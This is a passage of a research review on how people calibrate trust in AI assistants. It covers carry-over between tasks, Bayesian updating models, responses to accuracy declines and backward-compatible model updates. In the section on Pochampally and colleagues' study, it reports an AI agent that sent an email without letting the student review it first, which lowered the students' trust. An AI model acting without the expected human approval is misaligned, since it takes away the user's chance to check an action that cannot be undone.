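The effect of accuracy is also the better evidence of carry-over, because the researchers controlled the AI's accuracy but not the participants' beliefs. Someone who thinks well of all AIs will give a high estimate at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if the first task taught them nothing. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started each task with estimates about 8 points higher. The carry-over stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking,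 but this check did not include general trust.

Comparing each person only with themselves reduced the estimated carry-over to 4%, which was no longer significant. That figure is probably too low because each person contributed only two starting estimates, one for the second task and one for the third. Someone who started the second task with an unusually hopeful guess would tend to finish it with a high estimate, then start the third with a more ordinary guess. In this comparison, a high estimate would then seem to lead to a lower one, which can hide real carry-over.

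A rough estimate from accuracy avoids both problems. People starting the picture questions adjusted their estimates upwards by 9 points more than people starting the grammar questions. They had just come from tasks where the assistant did worse, so they may have been returning to a more usual starting level rather than expecting more of it on pictures. People's final estimates, worked back from the published regressions, were about 33 points higher for pictures than for grammar. The 5-point difference in starting estimates on the next task is about 16% of that gap.

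This 16% is an average over the second and third tasks, and by the third task everyone had already done the other two. If people based their guesses on everything they had seen, the order of those two would make no difference to their guesses on the third task. All the measured effect would then come from the second task, where the carry-over would be about 32%. The best guess is therefore between about 16% and 32%, with a wide margin of error.

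Carry-over of this size changed people's behaviour only slightly. Participants were more likely to hand over a question when they thought the assistant was accurate, and less likely when they felt confident themselves. For someone who would otherwise hand over half the questions, the regression implies that starting with a 5-point higher estimate of the assistant's accuracy would raise the share to between 52% and 53%.

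### Whether a rational person would start afresh

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over in their experiment as a departure from rationality. They reason that an AI's accuracy can vary from task to task, so a rational person would reset their beliefs when an unrelated task begins. But even if accuracy varies, accuracy on one task can still be evidence of accuracy on another. Planning a trip and correcting a sentence may require quite different skills in a person, while an AI's accuracy on both may depend on the model's size or how well its developer trained it.

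Take the earlier example of an AI that is equally likely to be strong (90% accurate) or weak (60%), and suppose that it is either strong on every task or weak on every task. Before seeing any answers, the manager should expect 75% accuracy on any task. If the AI then gets nine invoices out of ten right, the chance that it is strong rises to about 91%. She should now expect 0.91 × 90% + 0.09 × 60%, or about 87%, on business trips as well, rather than going back to 75%.

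Real AIs vary more across tasks than this. Suppose instead that the AI may be strong on one task and weak on another, but strength on one makes strength on the other more likely. The table shows how much of her expectations the manager should carry over, and what she should expect on the new task.

| Chance that an AI strong on one task is strong on the next | Rational carry-over | Expected accuracy after 9 right out of 10 | Expected accuracy after 6 right out of 10 |
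|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no connection) | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 65% | 30% | 79% | 71% |
| 80% | 60% | 82% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% | 87% | 61% |

A carry-over of 30% is right for someone who thinks that an AI that is strong on one task will also be strong on the next 65% of the time. That is a modest assumption about a single multipurpose assistant, and participants had no reason to rule it out.

Carrying over their expectations did mislead participants, because each person met all three accuracy levels. If the AI was 90% accurate on one task, it would be 30% or 60% accurate on the next, and if it was 30% accurate, it would next be 60% or 90% accurate, so high accuracy on one task was a sign of lower accuracy on the next. The researchers had designed the study this way, but the participants could not have known that.

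To show that people carry over their expectations too much, researchers could measure many real AIs on the same two tasks and calculate how well accuracy on one predicts accuracy on the other. Carry-over would be excessive if people's expectations for the second task depended more on the first than the AIs' accuracy did. A study by Kelly, Kumar and colleagues came close to this test. Its trivia players expected an AI's abilities in different subjects to be more closely linked than they were, but their AI partner may have been several different models.

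A cleaner experiment would tell participants that a lottery sets the AI's accuracy separately for each task. People who understood and believed this would have no rational basis for carrying their expectations over. Researchers could also test whether carry-over persists once people know the new task well. The manager has reason to judge the chatbot by its work on invoices before it arranges its first trip, but much less reason after its fiftieth.

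### Water for two imaginary crops

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested people who had already seen plenty of evidence about both tasks. They took the idea of choice independence from the economic theory of rational choice. It requires that someone who would give task A to an AI that is good at both A and B also give A to an AI that is equally good at A but bad at B. The researchers add that this holds only if performance on B carries no information about performance on A.

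In their experiment, 611 people played a farmer who predicts how much water two fictional crops need from the day's sunshine, temperature and wind. The researchers made one crop easy to predict by telling participants that wind mattered a great deal and temperature not at all. They gave no hint about the other crop. Participants saw 20 examples of the AI's predictions and errors for each crop, then did ten practice rounds with feedback. In ten paid rounds, they decided for each crop whether to use the AI's prediction or their own.

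The AI made the best possible predictions for both crops for some participants, but large systematic errors on one crop for others. The researchers also ran the experiment with unavoidable random error that was either small and constant or large and rare.

| Crop the AI predicted well | Kind of random error | Handed over when the AI was also good at the other crop | Handed over when it was bad at the other crop |
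|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78% | 73% (not significant) |
| Hard | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

Almost everyone would have done better by always using the AI for a crop it predicted well. But the AI's errors on the hard crop made people less willing to use it on the easy crop, where their own predictions were much better than on the hard one.

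This is harder to defend as rational than carry-over into an unfamiliar task. Participants had already seen 30 of the AI's predictions for the easy crop, so they could learn little more about its accuracy there from its record on the hard one. When random errors were large and rare, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop did not differ significantly with its performance on the hard crop, but they still handed over the easy crop less often when it had done poorly on the hard one. They also rated the AI as less reliable and trustworthy in general. Some may have avoided it because they disliked it overall, not because they expected worse predictions for the easy crop.

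Erlei and colleagues note one weakness in this evidence. Both tasks were about watering crops, so some participants may have mistakenly judged the AI's skill at irrigation as a whole instead of judging it separately for each task. People might not make that mistake when an AI's tasks are less alike, such as checking grammar and planning trips.

However, errors on the easy crop did not significantly reduce use of the AI on the hard crop, and in one version of the experiment they increased it. A quarter of participants had no confidence in their own predictions for the hard crop, compared with 5% for the easy one. People with no good alternative may keep using an AI even after their general opinion of it falls.

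That could explain why use did not fall, but not why it rose from 71% to 82%, which the researchers had not expected. In that version, the AI's predictions for the hard crop were exactly right about four times in five, which may have looked more impressive beside constant errors on the easy crop. But the same kind of contrast should have made the AI's easy-crop predictions look better when it failed on the hard crop, and people used those easy-crop predictions less. The rise appeared in only one of two versions, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs an AI based on it.

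### When people have no other evidence

In an experiment where people could not check the AI on the harder items, its errors on easier ones reduced their reliance on it. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people whether an AI had correctly identified a picture. Half saw animals and half saw shapes. Some animals were familiar, such as cats and horses, and others were obscure, such as the markhor, a wild goat. The shapes were either ordinary or invented by the researchers.

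Participants were never told the correct answers, but they could see when the AI mislabelled a familiar picture, such as one of a horse. As it made more mistakes on familiar pictures, they also agreed with it less on unfamiliar ones.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference from the crop experiment. The people predicting water needs had a record of how the AI did on the hard crop, while those looking at a markhor had only their experience with the horses to go on. A rational person in that position would also rely more on that experience.

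Most users of writing assistants can judge a draft for themselves but never see a correct answer. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) studied 32 bilingual professionals, including teachers, journalists and translators, who each wrote one advertisement for a wildlife charity in English and one in Spanish. They had help from a small language model that followed instructions and produced persuasive text better in English than in Spanish. In the English task, the 16 people who started with English asked the model to draft text 28 times, while the 16 who had already used it in Spanish did so 10 times.

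The researchers conclude that people generalised from the weaker Spanish assistant to the stronger English one. Another possible explanation is that the group that started in English included more people who like drafting with AI, as it also used the drafting feature more in Spanish. Random assignment makes a big difference between groups less likely, but with so few writers, a handful of keen users could produce one.

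If the effect is real, it could also be a habit. Someone who gets useful drafts in the first task may keep asking for them in the second without forming any view of how good the assistant's Spanish is. The difference in use had no measurable effect on donations. When 720 people read either an advertisement or the charity's mission statement and decided how much of £1.50 to donate, they gave about the same for both groups' advertisements.

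### Robots that pick up cans and cars that park

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) found that people carry over their expectations of an AI more between similar tasks, such as two parking manoeuvres, than between different ones, such as parking and changing lanes. Their 32 participants watched a household robot pick up objects or find its way around a room, and rode in a simulated self-driving car that parked or drove through traffic.

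In each setting, participants saw two demonstrations of one kind of task, either both successful or both failed. Before and after the demonstrations, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks. Afterwards, their trust in the household robot to do the task they had seen differed by 0.28 points from their trust in it to do another task of the same kind, and by 1.78 points from their trust in it to do a task of a different kind. The demonstrations changed trust more for tasks of the same kind than for tasks of a different kind, but they changed trust for both.

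After successful driving demonstrations, people also extended their trust more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. Their trust differed by 1.25 points between the task they had seen and an easier one, and by 2.43 points between that task and a harder one.

Soh and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a rational person's carry-over depends on similarity. It describes each task by a list of numbers, x, and measures the link between tasks x and x′ as

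k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))

where M determines how much each difference between the tasks counts. If there is only one difference, of size d, this becomes exp(−d²). When a person learns the machine's true score on task x, k is the share of any surprise that they should carry over to x′. At a distance of 0.5 the share is 78%, at 1 it is 37%, and at 2 it is only 2%. The 30% found with grammar, travel and pictures would correspond to a distance of about 1.1. (The scores in the model are an underlying measure of trust that it later converts into a probability, so the comparison with percentages is only approximate.)

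Similarity alone cannot explain the effect of difficulty, because parking in an empty lot and parking between cars are equally similar in either direction. The researchers therefore set the model's starting level of trust lower for tasks that people think are hard. One success on an easy task may then not be enough to overcome doubt about a hard one. Their models predicted people's trust on new tasks better than earlier models that gave each person a single level of trust in the machine.

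This supports the view that people carry over some of their expectations to a new task, rather than all or none, but it does not prove that they carry over the right amount. M describes which tasks people treat as alike, and a machine may not perform equally well on those tasks. The study is also small, and participants rated their trust after watching only two demonstrations, with nothing at stake. The results might differ if participants had to choose whether to let a real car change lanes.

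### From one algorithm to another

People may also apply what they learn about one AI to other AIs. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) used a survey experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks to test whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people avoid other, unrelated algorithms. According to the summary by Biswas and colleagues, it made people less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues propose that the effect works through "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly a person's confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.

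Resetting expectations is a better standard for different companies' systems than for a single assistant, because one company's poor weather forecast is little evidence about another company's film recommendations. But it can be rational to carry over a little. Someone who has hardly ever used algorithms may not know whether they are generally any good, and one failure is some evidence about that. A person who has already used hundreds should barely change their opinion of the rest after one more failure.

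Someone might also conclude from a failure that they are bad at working with algorithms, and reasonably expect trouble with the next one. This is consistent with an explanation based on collective efficacy. To distinguish this self-doubt from a lower opinion of algorithms, researchers could have some people try an algorithm themselves and show others a stranger's failed attempt with the same one.

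Moral judgments may spread between AIs too. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis in which people who saw one AI cause harm became more distrustful of AIs in general. The corresponding effect for humans was weaker. People can distrust AIs morally without expecting them to be worse at a task such as grammar.

### One agent, five errands

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) seems at first to contradict carry-over. In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students had it find a tuition deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internships, plan a two-day schedule, and check which file to submit as a final assignment.

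On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average trust was 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. The researchers conclude that people decide how much to trust the agent separately for each task, rather than having one level of trust in it.

They attribute the low trust in the email task mainly to the agent sending the message without showing it to the student first. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought a person should have had a chance to review it. The assignment check involved higher stakes, but students could review the agent's choice before submitting anything, and they trusted the agent about as much as they did with the schedule. The email's quality may also have lowered trust, since students rated its success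 at 3.70, compared with 4.30 or more for the other tasks.

Trust in an agent can vary by task and still carry over from one task to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students usually expect an agent to be right 80% of the time when it looks for files and 60% of the time when it writes emails. After the file search, one student puts its accuracy on files at 90% and another puts it at 70%. If 30% of each student's difference from the usual 80% carries over to emails, the first will expect 63% accuracy on emails and the second 57%. Both expect less on emails than on files, but the student with the better experience still expects more than the other.

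Comparing average trust across tasks shows the large drop from files to emails but not the carry-over, which appears only when researchers compare students who had different experiences on the first task. All 20 students did the five tasks in the same order, so they had all just seen the agent send an email when they reached the internship comparison. Their trust rose to 3.95 on the internship task, but it might have been higher if the agent had asked before sending the email.

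Pochampally and colleagues also suggest that beliefs about an agent's competence may carry over while people's wish for control depends on the task. After a month of good invoices and several good letters, the office manager may be confident that the chatbot will write a polite email to an important client. She may still want to read it before it goes out, because she has information about the client that the chatbot lacks or because an email cannot be taken back. If researchers counted only how often she let the chatbot send emails without her approval, they would underestimate how much of her confidence had carried over.

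## When the AI's accuracy changes during use

Suppose an office manager's chatbot checks invoices well for a month, then starts making more mistakes because a supplier changes its invoice layout or the developer updates the model. An accountant reviews every invoice a few days later, so the manager learns which of the chatbot's answers were right. The more weight she still gives to the good month, the longer she will take to stop relying on the chatbot.

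### Why a good record slows the response

The standard model for learning a success rate from right and wrong answers is the Beta-binomial model. It gives a person's belief about the AI's accuracy as

belief = (a + correct answers) / (a + b + all answers)

where a and b stand for the prior belief, as if the person had already seen a right answers and b wrong ones. With a = b = 1, the manager starts at 50% and is easy to sway. After 45 correct answers in 50, her belief is 46/52, or 88.5%.

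Now the chatbot's accuracy drops to 60%, while the manager alone gets 75% of invoices right. She would do better to ignore it immediately, but she gives each of the 50 old results the same weight as each new one. After n more invoices, her expected belief is (46 + 0.6n)/(52 + n), which falls below 75% only after about 47 invoices. If she had seen 90 correct answers in 100 before the drop, her belief would have started almost the same (89.2%) but taken about 97 invoices to fall below 75%.

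She would notice a bigger drop sooner but make just as many extra errors first. If accuracy fell to 20%, her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy would fall below her own 75% after about 13 invoices. In either case, she makes about 7 more errors by following the chatbot than she would have made alone. This is because 46 right answers out of 52 is a surplus of 7 over what someone with 75% accuracy would expect to get, and she won't rate the chatbot below herself until that surplus is gone. After 90 correct answers in 100, the surplus is 14.5.

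She could react faster by giving each new outcome a fixed weight, such as 0.1:

new belief = 0.9 × old belief + 0.1 × result

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Starting from 88.5%, her expected belief now falls below 75% after about 7 invoices, at a cost of roughly one extra error. But she also overreacts to chance errors when nothing has changed. Two errors in a row take her from 88.5% to 71.7%, and an AI that is still right 90% of the time makes two in a row about once in every 110 answers. Under the Beta-binomial model, the same two errors would take her only to 85.2%.

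Neither rule is best in general. The Beta-binomial model assumes that the AI's accuracy never changes, so it gives an answer from last month as much weight as one from this morning. The fixed weight is equivalent to using about ten answers' worth of evidence, which makes sense only if accuracy changes often. Users seldom know how often it changes. They may also adjust more slowly than either rule. The people in the grammar, travel and picture experiment moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied, which here would increase the number of invoices from 47 to about 135.

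### Steady machines and unsteady ones

The model also assumes that people notice every error. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested this with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system was meant to detect malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very well with either system.

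A decline that follows a long steady period therefore probably begins when busy people are watching least. Missed errors can distort the manager's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy as well as delay her learning. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and she counts half of its errors as right answers, it will seem 80% accurate to her. Her estimate will then never fall below 75%, however many invoices she sees.

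### A chess adviser that gets worse

In a more recent experiment, Chong and colleagues gave 100 people 30 chess problems with advice from an AI. After the 20th problem, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other. Liu (2026) reanalysed the results in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. In the group whose AI got worse, 70% of final moves were good in the ten problems before the change, 21% in the next five, and 33% in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable fall, so harder problems can't explain the drop.

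After the AI's accuracy fell to 20%, participants scored 21%, about what they would have scored by always following its advice. Before the change, they scored 70%, when always following it would have given them about 80%. They apparently rejected some good advice before the change and accepted nearly all the bad advice after it. The scores don't prove this, because a weak player could also score 21% by rejecting the advice and choosing poor moves.

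The recovery in the last five problems was quick by the standard of the Beta-binomial model. Under that model, someone who had seen 16 good suggestions in 20 would estimate the AI's accuracy at 77%. After ten more suggestions at the new rate, their estimate would still be 59%, and they would keep following the AI unless they thought they could solve more than 59% of the problems alone. So some participants either gave recent results extra weight or were that confident in their own chess ability.

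Liu also reports that only 8% of the participants included in this measure recovered at least 90% of their earlier performance. That threshold is too high, because their earlier scores included the help of a good AI, and nobody can regain that help by learning to ignore a bad one. A fairer target would be how well each person played alone.

### Five confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied a brief decline in an AI's accuracy. Participants in an online betting game saw 60 questions with made-up premises, so nobody could know the answers. For each question, a simulated AI gave an answer and a confidence level. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then saw the result.

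The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, ranging from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. One group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence of at least 70%, then 45 normal ones. This group bet 5 cents on average, while a group that saw only normal answers bet 7 cents. Five right answers given with very low confidence also lowered bets, but by less.

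In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgments correct, up to question 40 | Judgments correct, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
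| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

One confident error had no significant effect on bets, but three significantly lowered them. Beyond five, bets did not fall further. In the last 20 questions, participants who had seen five confident errors judged the AI's answers almost as well as those who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they still bet 1.5 cents less. They had relearned how to judge the AI's answers but had not regained the confidence to act on them. This cost them money, since someone who is right 90% of the time and doesn't mind risk should bet the full 10 cents every time.

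Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the recovery as very slow, but this may mostly follow from counting right and wrong answers rather than from resentment. Suppose a participant keeps a separate count of answers with confidence of 70% or more. The first ten questions contain about three of these, all correct, followed by five wrong ones. With a = b = 1, the participant's estimate of the chance that such an answer is correct drops to about 38%. The 45 normal questions that follow contain only about 12 more, enough to bring the estimate back to 72%. Without the confident errors, it would have reached about 94%. So the Beta-binomial model also predicts a lasting loss of trust in confident answers, though it gives no reason to bet less on the others.

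When the AI made confident errors only on maths questions, or only on trivia, participants' later bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. This is another case of carry-over, and quite a large one, even though participants could see which type each question was.

People can learn a new meaning for a confidence signal if that meaning stays the same for long enough. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got better with practice at telling when an AI was right, even when its confidence was systematically distorted or inverted. The betting game was harder in one respect, because the signal was misleading for five questions and then went back to normal. Participants had no way to know whether it would become misleading again.

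### How people read a run of results

The order of an AI's successes and failures can help a person notice a decline in its accuracy. Four successes followed by four failures may mean that the AI is getting worse, and the reverse may mean that it is improving. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested whether people interpret AI results this way. They recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from 810, excluding the fastest and slowest participants. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and said for each sequence whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. The researchers told some participants that the sequences came from an AI's stock-price predictions, others that they came from a person's, and others that they came from rolls of dice.

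People were much more likely to count on a success after seeing a sequence with more successes. Each mostly unsuccessful sequence had a mirror image with the successes and failures swapped. The share of people counting on a success was higher after the mostly successful version, by 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human forecaster and 30 for the dice. The AI and human figures did not differ significantly in a simple test, but the reaction to the human was slightly stronger in the researchers' regression.

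The order of the results hardly changed the average answer for the AI or the human. The researchers compared sequences such as success, failure, success, failure and then four successes with the same sequence in reverse. For dice, moving the successes to the end made people 14 points less likely to count on another success, which is the gambler's fallacy (the belief that luck is due to turn). In the regression, people showed a weak form of the same tendency with the AI.

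This fits the Beta-binomial model, in which order makes no difference, much better than the fixed-weight model. If participants had given each new outcome a weight of 0.1, moving the successes to the end of these sequences should have had about a quarter of the effect of swapping successes and failures. People who read an AI's results as these participants did would be slow to notice a decline in its accuracy. But eight outcomes is a small sample, and predicting daily share prices involves a lot of luck, so participants may have thought a real change in skill was unlikely. They might look harder for a trend in the accuracy of an AI that reads X-rays.

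Herold and colleagues also found no sign that people are especially unforgiving towards AI. After the 24 sequences, participants learned how many of their own guesses had been right, with the study arranged so that some did well and others badly. They then chose whether an AI or a human would supply one last sequence. Among those who had read AI results, 65% stayed with the AI after doing well and 47% after doing badly. Among those who had read human results, 25% stayed with the human after doing well and 12% after doing badly. The two drops did not differ significantly. This is only indirect evidence of how people react to an AI's errors, because the feedback concerned the participants' guesses rather than the AI's accuracy.

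### When nobody reveals the right answers

If the accountant stopped checking the invoices, the manager could not count how often the chatbot was right. She could still judge the chatbot by how often it agreed with her when she felt sure. Lu and Yin found people doing this in their 2021 experiments, where participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again.

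In the first experiment, 301 online workers began with 20 cases that most people feel sure about. Lu and Yin scripted three versions of the AI. All three were right on 70% of these cases, but they gave the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. The participants then judged ten cases that most people are unsure about, on which the three versions gave identical advice. People whose AI had always given the popular answer were significantly more likely to switch to its advice than people whose AI had done so 40% of the time. This held for both good and bad advice.

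This rule shows a decline more clearly when people's confident answers are right more often. Suppose the AI's accuracy on two-option cases falls from 90% to 60%, and its errors are independent of the person's. For someone whose confident answers are right 95% of the time, agreement with the AI falls from 86% to 59%, which is easy to notice. If those answers are right only 60% of the time, agreement falls from 58% to 52%, which could easily be due to chance.

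The rule completely misses a decline if the AI gets worse only on cases where the person is unsure, which may be where they most need help. The manager will notice if the chatbot starts misreading totals, but may not notice if it starts getting the tax treatment of foreign suppliers wrong.

Agreement can rise while accuracy falls if the AI starts making the same mistakes as its users. Lu and Yin's second experiment included one AI that was right on 80% of the first 20 cases and gave the popular answer on 50%, and another that was right on 50% and gave the popular answer on 80%. No participant switched between them, but a user moved from the first to the second without being told would have an AI that was 30 percentage points less accurate and agreed with them much more often.

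In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot sided with the participant exactly twice in the four opening conversations, whether it was always right or always wrong, so participants couldn't tell from its agreement whether it was accurate. In the second experiment, participants never saw the correct answers. On the last question, 90% adopted the always-right chatbot's answer and 89% adopted the always-wrong chatbot's answer.

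On a scale from 1 to 7, those participants rated how often the always-wrong chatbot had been incorrect at 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one. Yet they followed its advice just as often. They felt very unsure about the last question, so they may have preferred doubtful advice to none. A vague sense that an AI has been making mistakes may therefore not be enough to change what people do.

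Telling people an AI's overall accuracy makes their reliance on it depend much less on how often it agrees with them. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, the 466 participants learned after the first 20 cases that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Those told 80% then relied on the AI more, and earlier agreement had no significant separate effect. The accuracy figure helps while it is current, but if the AI gets worse and the figure isn't updated, people could dismiss disagreements that they would otherwise have taken as a warning.

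### Updates that add errors where people had learned to rely

Users' learned trust in an AI can also become misplaced when its overall accuracy improves. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust an AI's advice on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she doesn't know about this change.

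The numbers below are invented. They assume a doctor who is right on 75% of all patients when working alone.

| Right answers | 300 elderly patients | 700 younger patients | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 294 (98%) | 490 (70%) | 784 |
| New AI | 180 (60%) | 665 (95%) | 845 |
| Doctor alone | 225 (75%) | 525 (75%) | 750 |

With the old AI, the doctor follows its advice on elderly patients, decides alone on younger ones, and gets 294 + 525 = 819 right. With the new one, she gets 180 + 525 = 705 right if she keeps the same habits. Her accuracy falls by 11 percentage points even though the AI's has risen by 6. If she knew that the new version was strong on younger patients and weak on elderly ones, she could follow it only on the younger ones and get 225 + 665 = 890 right.

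The Beta-binomial model shows why she would notice the AI's decline on elderly patients later than its improvement on younger ones. If she had seen the old AI get 49 out of 50 elderly patients and 35 out of 50 younger patients right, she would need about 74 more elderly patients before her estimate of its accuracy for that group fell below 75%. She would need only about 16 more younger patients before her estimate for them rose above 75%, because it started close to that level. But she would discover the improvement only if she still looked at the advice she had learned to ignore.

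Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right on every input where the user correctly trusted the old one. Since developers rarely know what each user expects, they also propose a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. A score of 100% means that the update has added no errors. The score doesn't account for whether users relied on the answers that were lost. In the example, it could be as high as 85% even though all the lost answers are on patients for whom the doctor relied on the AI.

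The researchers tested updates with the assembly-line game and its AI, Marvin. Workers played 150 rounds, and after 75 an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors, so an AI that used to fail on all blue squares might now fail only on small ones. For another, it also introduced errors where Marvin had been right before. The first kind of update raised workers' scores, while the second lowered them below the scores of workers whose Marvin was not updated. Performance dropped after the change, then levelled off as workers learned the new pattern. These workers had more help than the doctor does, because they saw the correct answer after every round and the pattern followed a simple rule.

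Ordinary retraining produces many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and measured what share of the old version's right answers the new version kept. For one kind of model, this compatibility score was 72% when predicting reoffending, 66% for credit risk and 40% for deaths in hospital. With a score of 40%, the new version can be at least as accurate overall only if the old one was right on no more than 62.5% of cases. The reported improvement was in how well the model ranked patients by risk, so the new version may not have given more right answers.

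Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during retraining for errors on examples the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a small penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, while full compatibility could reduce performance a lot. A developer who can't avoid new errors could tell users where they occur.

### Slow adjustment and sudden distrust

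A well-known line of research suggests that people can also stop trusting an AI too soon, whereas the main danger so far has been that they trust it for too long. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2022) describes experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when they had also seen it outperform humans. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and some now take precautions against it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants were told beforehand that an AI with 85% accuracy might miss images that look easy, so that one odd mistake would not put them off.

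The two views conflict less once we account for how many of the AI's answers a person has seen. Suppose someone who has never used an AI expects it to be right 90% of the time, and this expectation carries as much weight as ten answers (a = 9, b = 1). If the AI's first two answers are wrong, the person's belief falls from 90% to 75%. If the person has already seen it get 90 of 100 answers right, the same two errors lower the belief only from 90% to 88%. The same rule therefore makes new users lose trust quickly and experienced users lose it slowly.

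Experiments have mostly tested new users. When given feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' study changed their behaviour within four conversations. When the chatbot disagreed with them and was always right, the share who switched to its answer rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. When it was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. Errors began after 10 answers in the betting game and after 20 in the chess experiment, and Marvin's update came after 75 rounds. None of these experiments tested people who had used an AI every day for a year, which is the case where the model predicts the slowest reaction.

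Some apparent distrust may also come from comparing different people. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what participants did after an AI contradicted something they were almost certain of and failed to change their mind. On the next task, they changed their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. Most of this difference reflected who had these experiences and when. After adjustment for differences between participants, the round, and how sure people already were, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer significant. Movement towards the AI's recommendation remained significantly lower, but by a tiny amount.

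Reliance also depends on how good people think they are at the task, because they compare the AI with themselves. Tse and colleagues had people forecast share prices with help from an algorithm and told them how well it performed overall. When participants could adjust their forecasts freely, those with little experience of the task relied about equally on a good algorithm and a poor one. Those who had practised and knew their own skill relied less on both, but they still gave the poor algorithm some weight even when they could infer that they were better than it, and this made their forecasts worse.

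People who can judge each answer for themselves may not need to track the AI's overall accuracy. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people identified everyday objects in 256 distorted pictures, most of them with an AI's help, and saw the correct answer after each. They came close to the best possible combination of their own answers and the AI's, even when the AI was less accurate than they were. The AI's accuracy did not change during the experiment. If it had fallen, they would probably have coped well, because someone who recognizes the object in a picture has little reason to accept a wrong answer.

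Sudden distrust is therefore most likely when the AI makes confident errors early and close together, on cases the person can judge, and when the person has a good alternative. Slow adjustment is most likely after a long good record, when errors are scattered or look plausible, feedback is delayed or missing, and the person has other work to do. The manager's situation is closer to the second, because she has a month of good results, a few extra errors among many right answers, and an accountant who reports days later.

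If the manager trusts a failing chatbot for too long, the accountant's reports will eventually change her mind. But if she gives up on it after a bad week and goes back to checking invoices by hand, she stops seeing its answers and would not know if it had been fixed. Participants in the betting game saw the AI return to normal because they had to judge every answer, whether they trusted it or not. The manager could find out whether the chatbot had been fixed with little effort, by still running one invoice in ten through it and comparing the results.

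## How long trained calibration lasts

In April, the office manager finds that her chatbot gets only 50% of photographed receipts right. She gets 75% right on her own, so she stops giving it receipts. In June the developer updates the model, which now gets 95% right. In September she still remembers the April lesson and reads every receipt herself, so she gets 75% right. A colleague who learned the same lesson but forgot it accepts whatever the chatbot reads and gets 95% right.

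Whether the lesson has lasted depends on whether the manager remembers it, whether she still acts on it, and whether it is still true of the AI she now uses. A memory test in September would give her full marks and her colleague none, although the colleague is making better use of the chatbot. If the developer had not fixed the weakness, the colleague would have got only 50 right. (An update can also add weaknesses, as in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, and remembering the old version is no protection against those.)

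Neither of them knows what the update changed. With these numbers, the manager should drop the lesson if she thinks there is more than a 56% chance that the developer has fixed the weakness. She can test this by giving the chatbot ten receipts that she has already checked. If the weakness is fixed, the chatbot will get at least eight right about 99% of the time, compared with about 5% for the old version.

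### Hearing about failures and seeing them

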